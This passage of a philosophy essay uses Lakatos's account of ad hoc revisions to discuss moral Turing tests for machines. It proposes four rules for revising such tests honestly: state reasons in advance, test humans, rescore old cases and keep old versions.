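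Lakatos's work on mathematics shows another way to protect a claim. Euler's formula states that a solid's corners, minus its edges, plus its faces, equal two. For a cube that is 8 − 12 + 6. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it gives four. One can save the formula by ruling that hollow solids don't count, and then excluding each new counterexample in the same way. Eventually the formula covers only the solids that satisfy it. "Anything that passes is a moral agent, unless it is a machine" is a rule of this sort. It ensures that no machine will ever count as a moral agent, without giving a reason to exclude machines.

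Blanket exclusions can also remove the wrong cases. A ban on solids with tunnels would exclude some that satisfy Euler's formula, such as a cube with a square hole drilled through it. Similarly, a ban on moral agents that learned their moral vocabulary by imitation would exclude all humans as well as chatbots.

Lakatos is of limited help with moral agency. Véliz's requirement that a moral agent be able to feel yields no predictions about behaviour, but it isn't ad hoc, because she has an independent argument for it. Lakatos judged philosophical projects differently. He complained that Carnap had set out to explain how facts support scientific theories and had ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. In Lakatos's view, the work had come to solve only problems it had created. By that standard, a new definition of "moral agent" should help people decide whom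 to blame, rather than only produce further disputes about the definition.

Lakatos's criterion can also mislead, because a revision that looks like an excuse may later turn out to have been right. In 1974, with his encouragement, his student Urbach argued that the programme of explaining differences between groups' IQ scores by their environments was degenerating. In 1987 researchers learned of very large differences between the scores of successive generations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme became the more successful one.

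### Rules for revising a test

Four rules would make it easier to see whether someone has revised a test honestly: state the reasons before seeing the results, give the new test to humans, rescore the old cases, and keep the old versions. *Summits and Goalposts* supports stating reasons in advance and compares new ARC-AGI tests to pre-registration, in which researchers publish an experiment's plan before running it. The other three rules are inferences from the cases above, and so is applying all four to moral agency.

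Allen, Varner and Zinser followed the rule about reasons. In 2000, they described a machine that might fail the MTT by being too good, so they can't have invented the cMTT to help GPT-4. But testers can't foresee every fault. If a machine passed by looking up its answers, it would be a mistake to keep the test just because nobody had raised the problem beforehand. The testers could announce their correction and the reason for it, then try the new version on machines they hadn't yet examined.

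Giving the new test to people guards against standards that we apply only to machines. Suppose the new version fails anyone whose verdict changes with the order of the options, and 40 of 100 ordinary adults fail. Then failing can't show that a machine isn't a moral agent unless we are prepared to say the same about those 40 adults. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a similar demand from four researchers writing in *Nature*, who want comparisons of intelligence that aren't biased towards human beings. Giving the test to people is less useful when every adult passes, because a test that suits human beings may still be easy for an imitator.

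Rescoring old cases shows whether the machines have changed or only the test. If ten machines passed the old version and only four of them pass the new one, a hospital that owns one of the other six should know that its machine hasn't deteriorated. Rescoring also helps expose changes made to serve someone's interests. If a revision alters the result for just one robot, and that robot's manufacturer proposed it, the other manufacturers will want a very good reason for it. Testers who have changed only the marking can rescore recorded answers, but if they have changed the questions, they need the old machines, which developers may have withdrawn.

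Versions of the test need to be kept separate because they are easy to confuse. When Brophy describes behaviour that fits accepted norms as passing "a Moral Turing Test", he cites the experiment in which GPT-4 failed the MTT and passed only the comparative version. A hospital whose contract requires a robot to pass "the moral Turing test" should therefore specify the version, the length of the conversation and who the judges are. Otherwise the manufacturer can choose them after finding out which choices let its robot pass.
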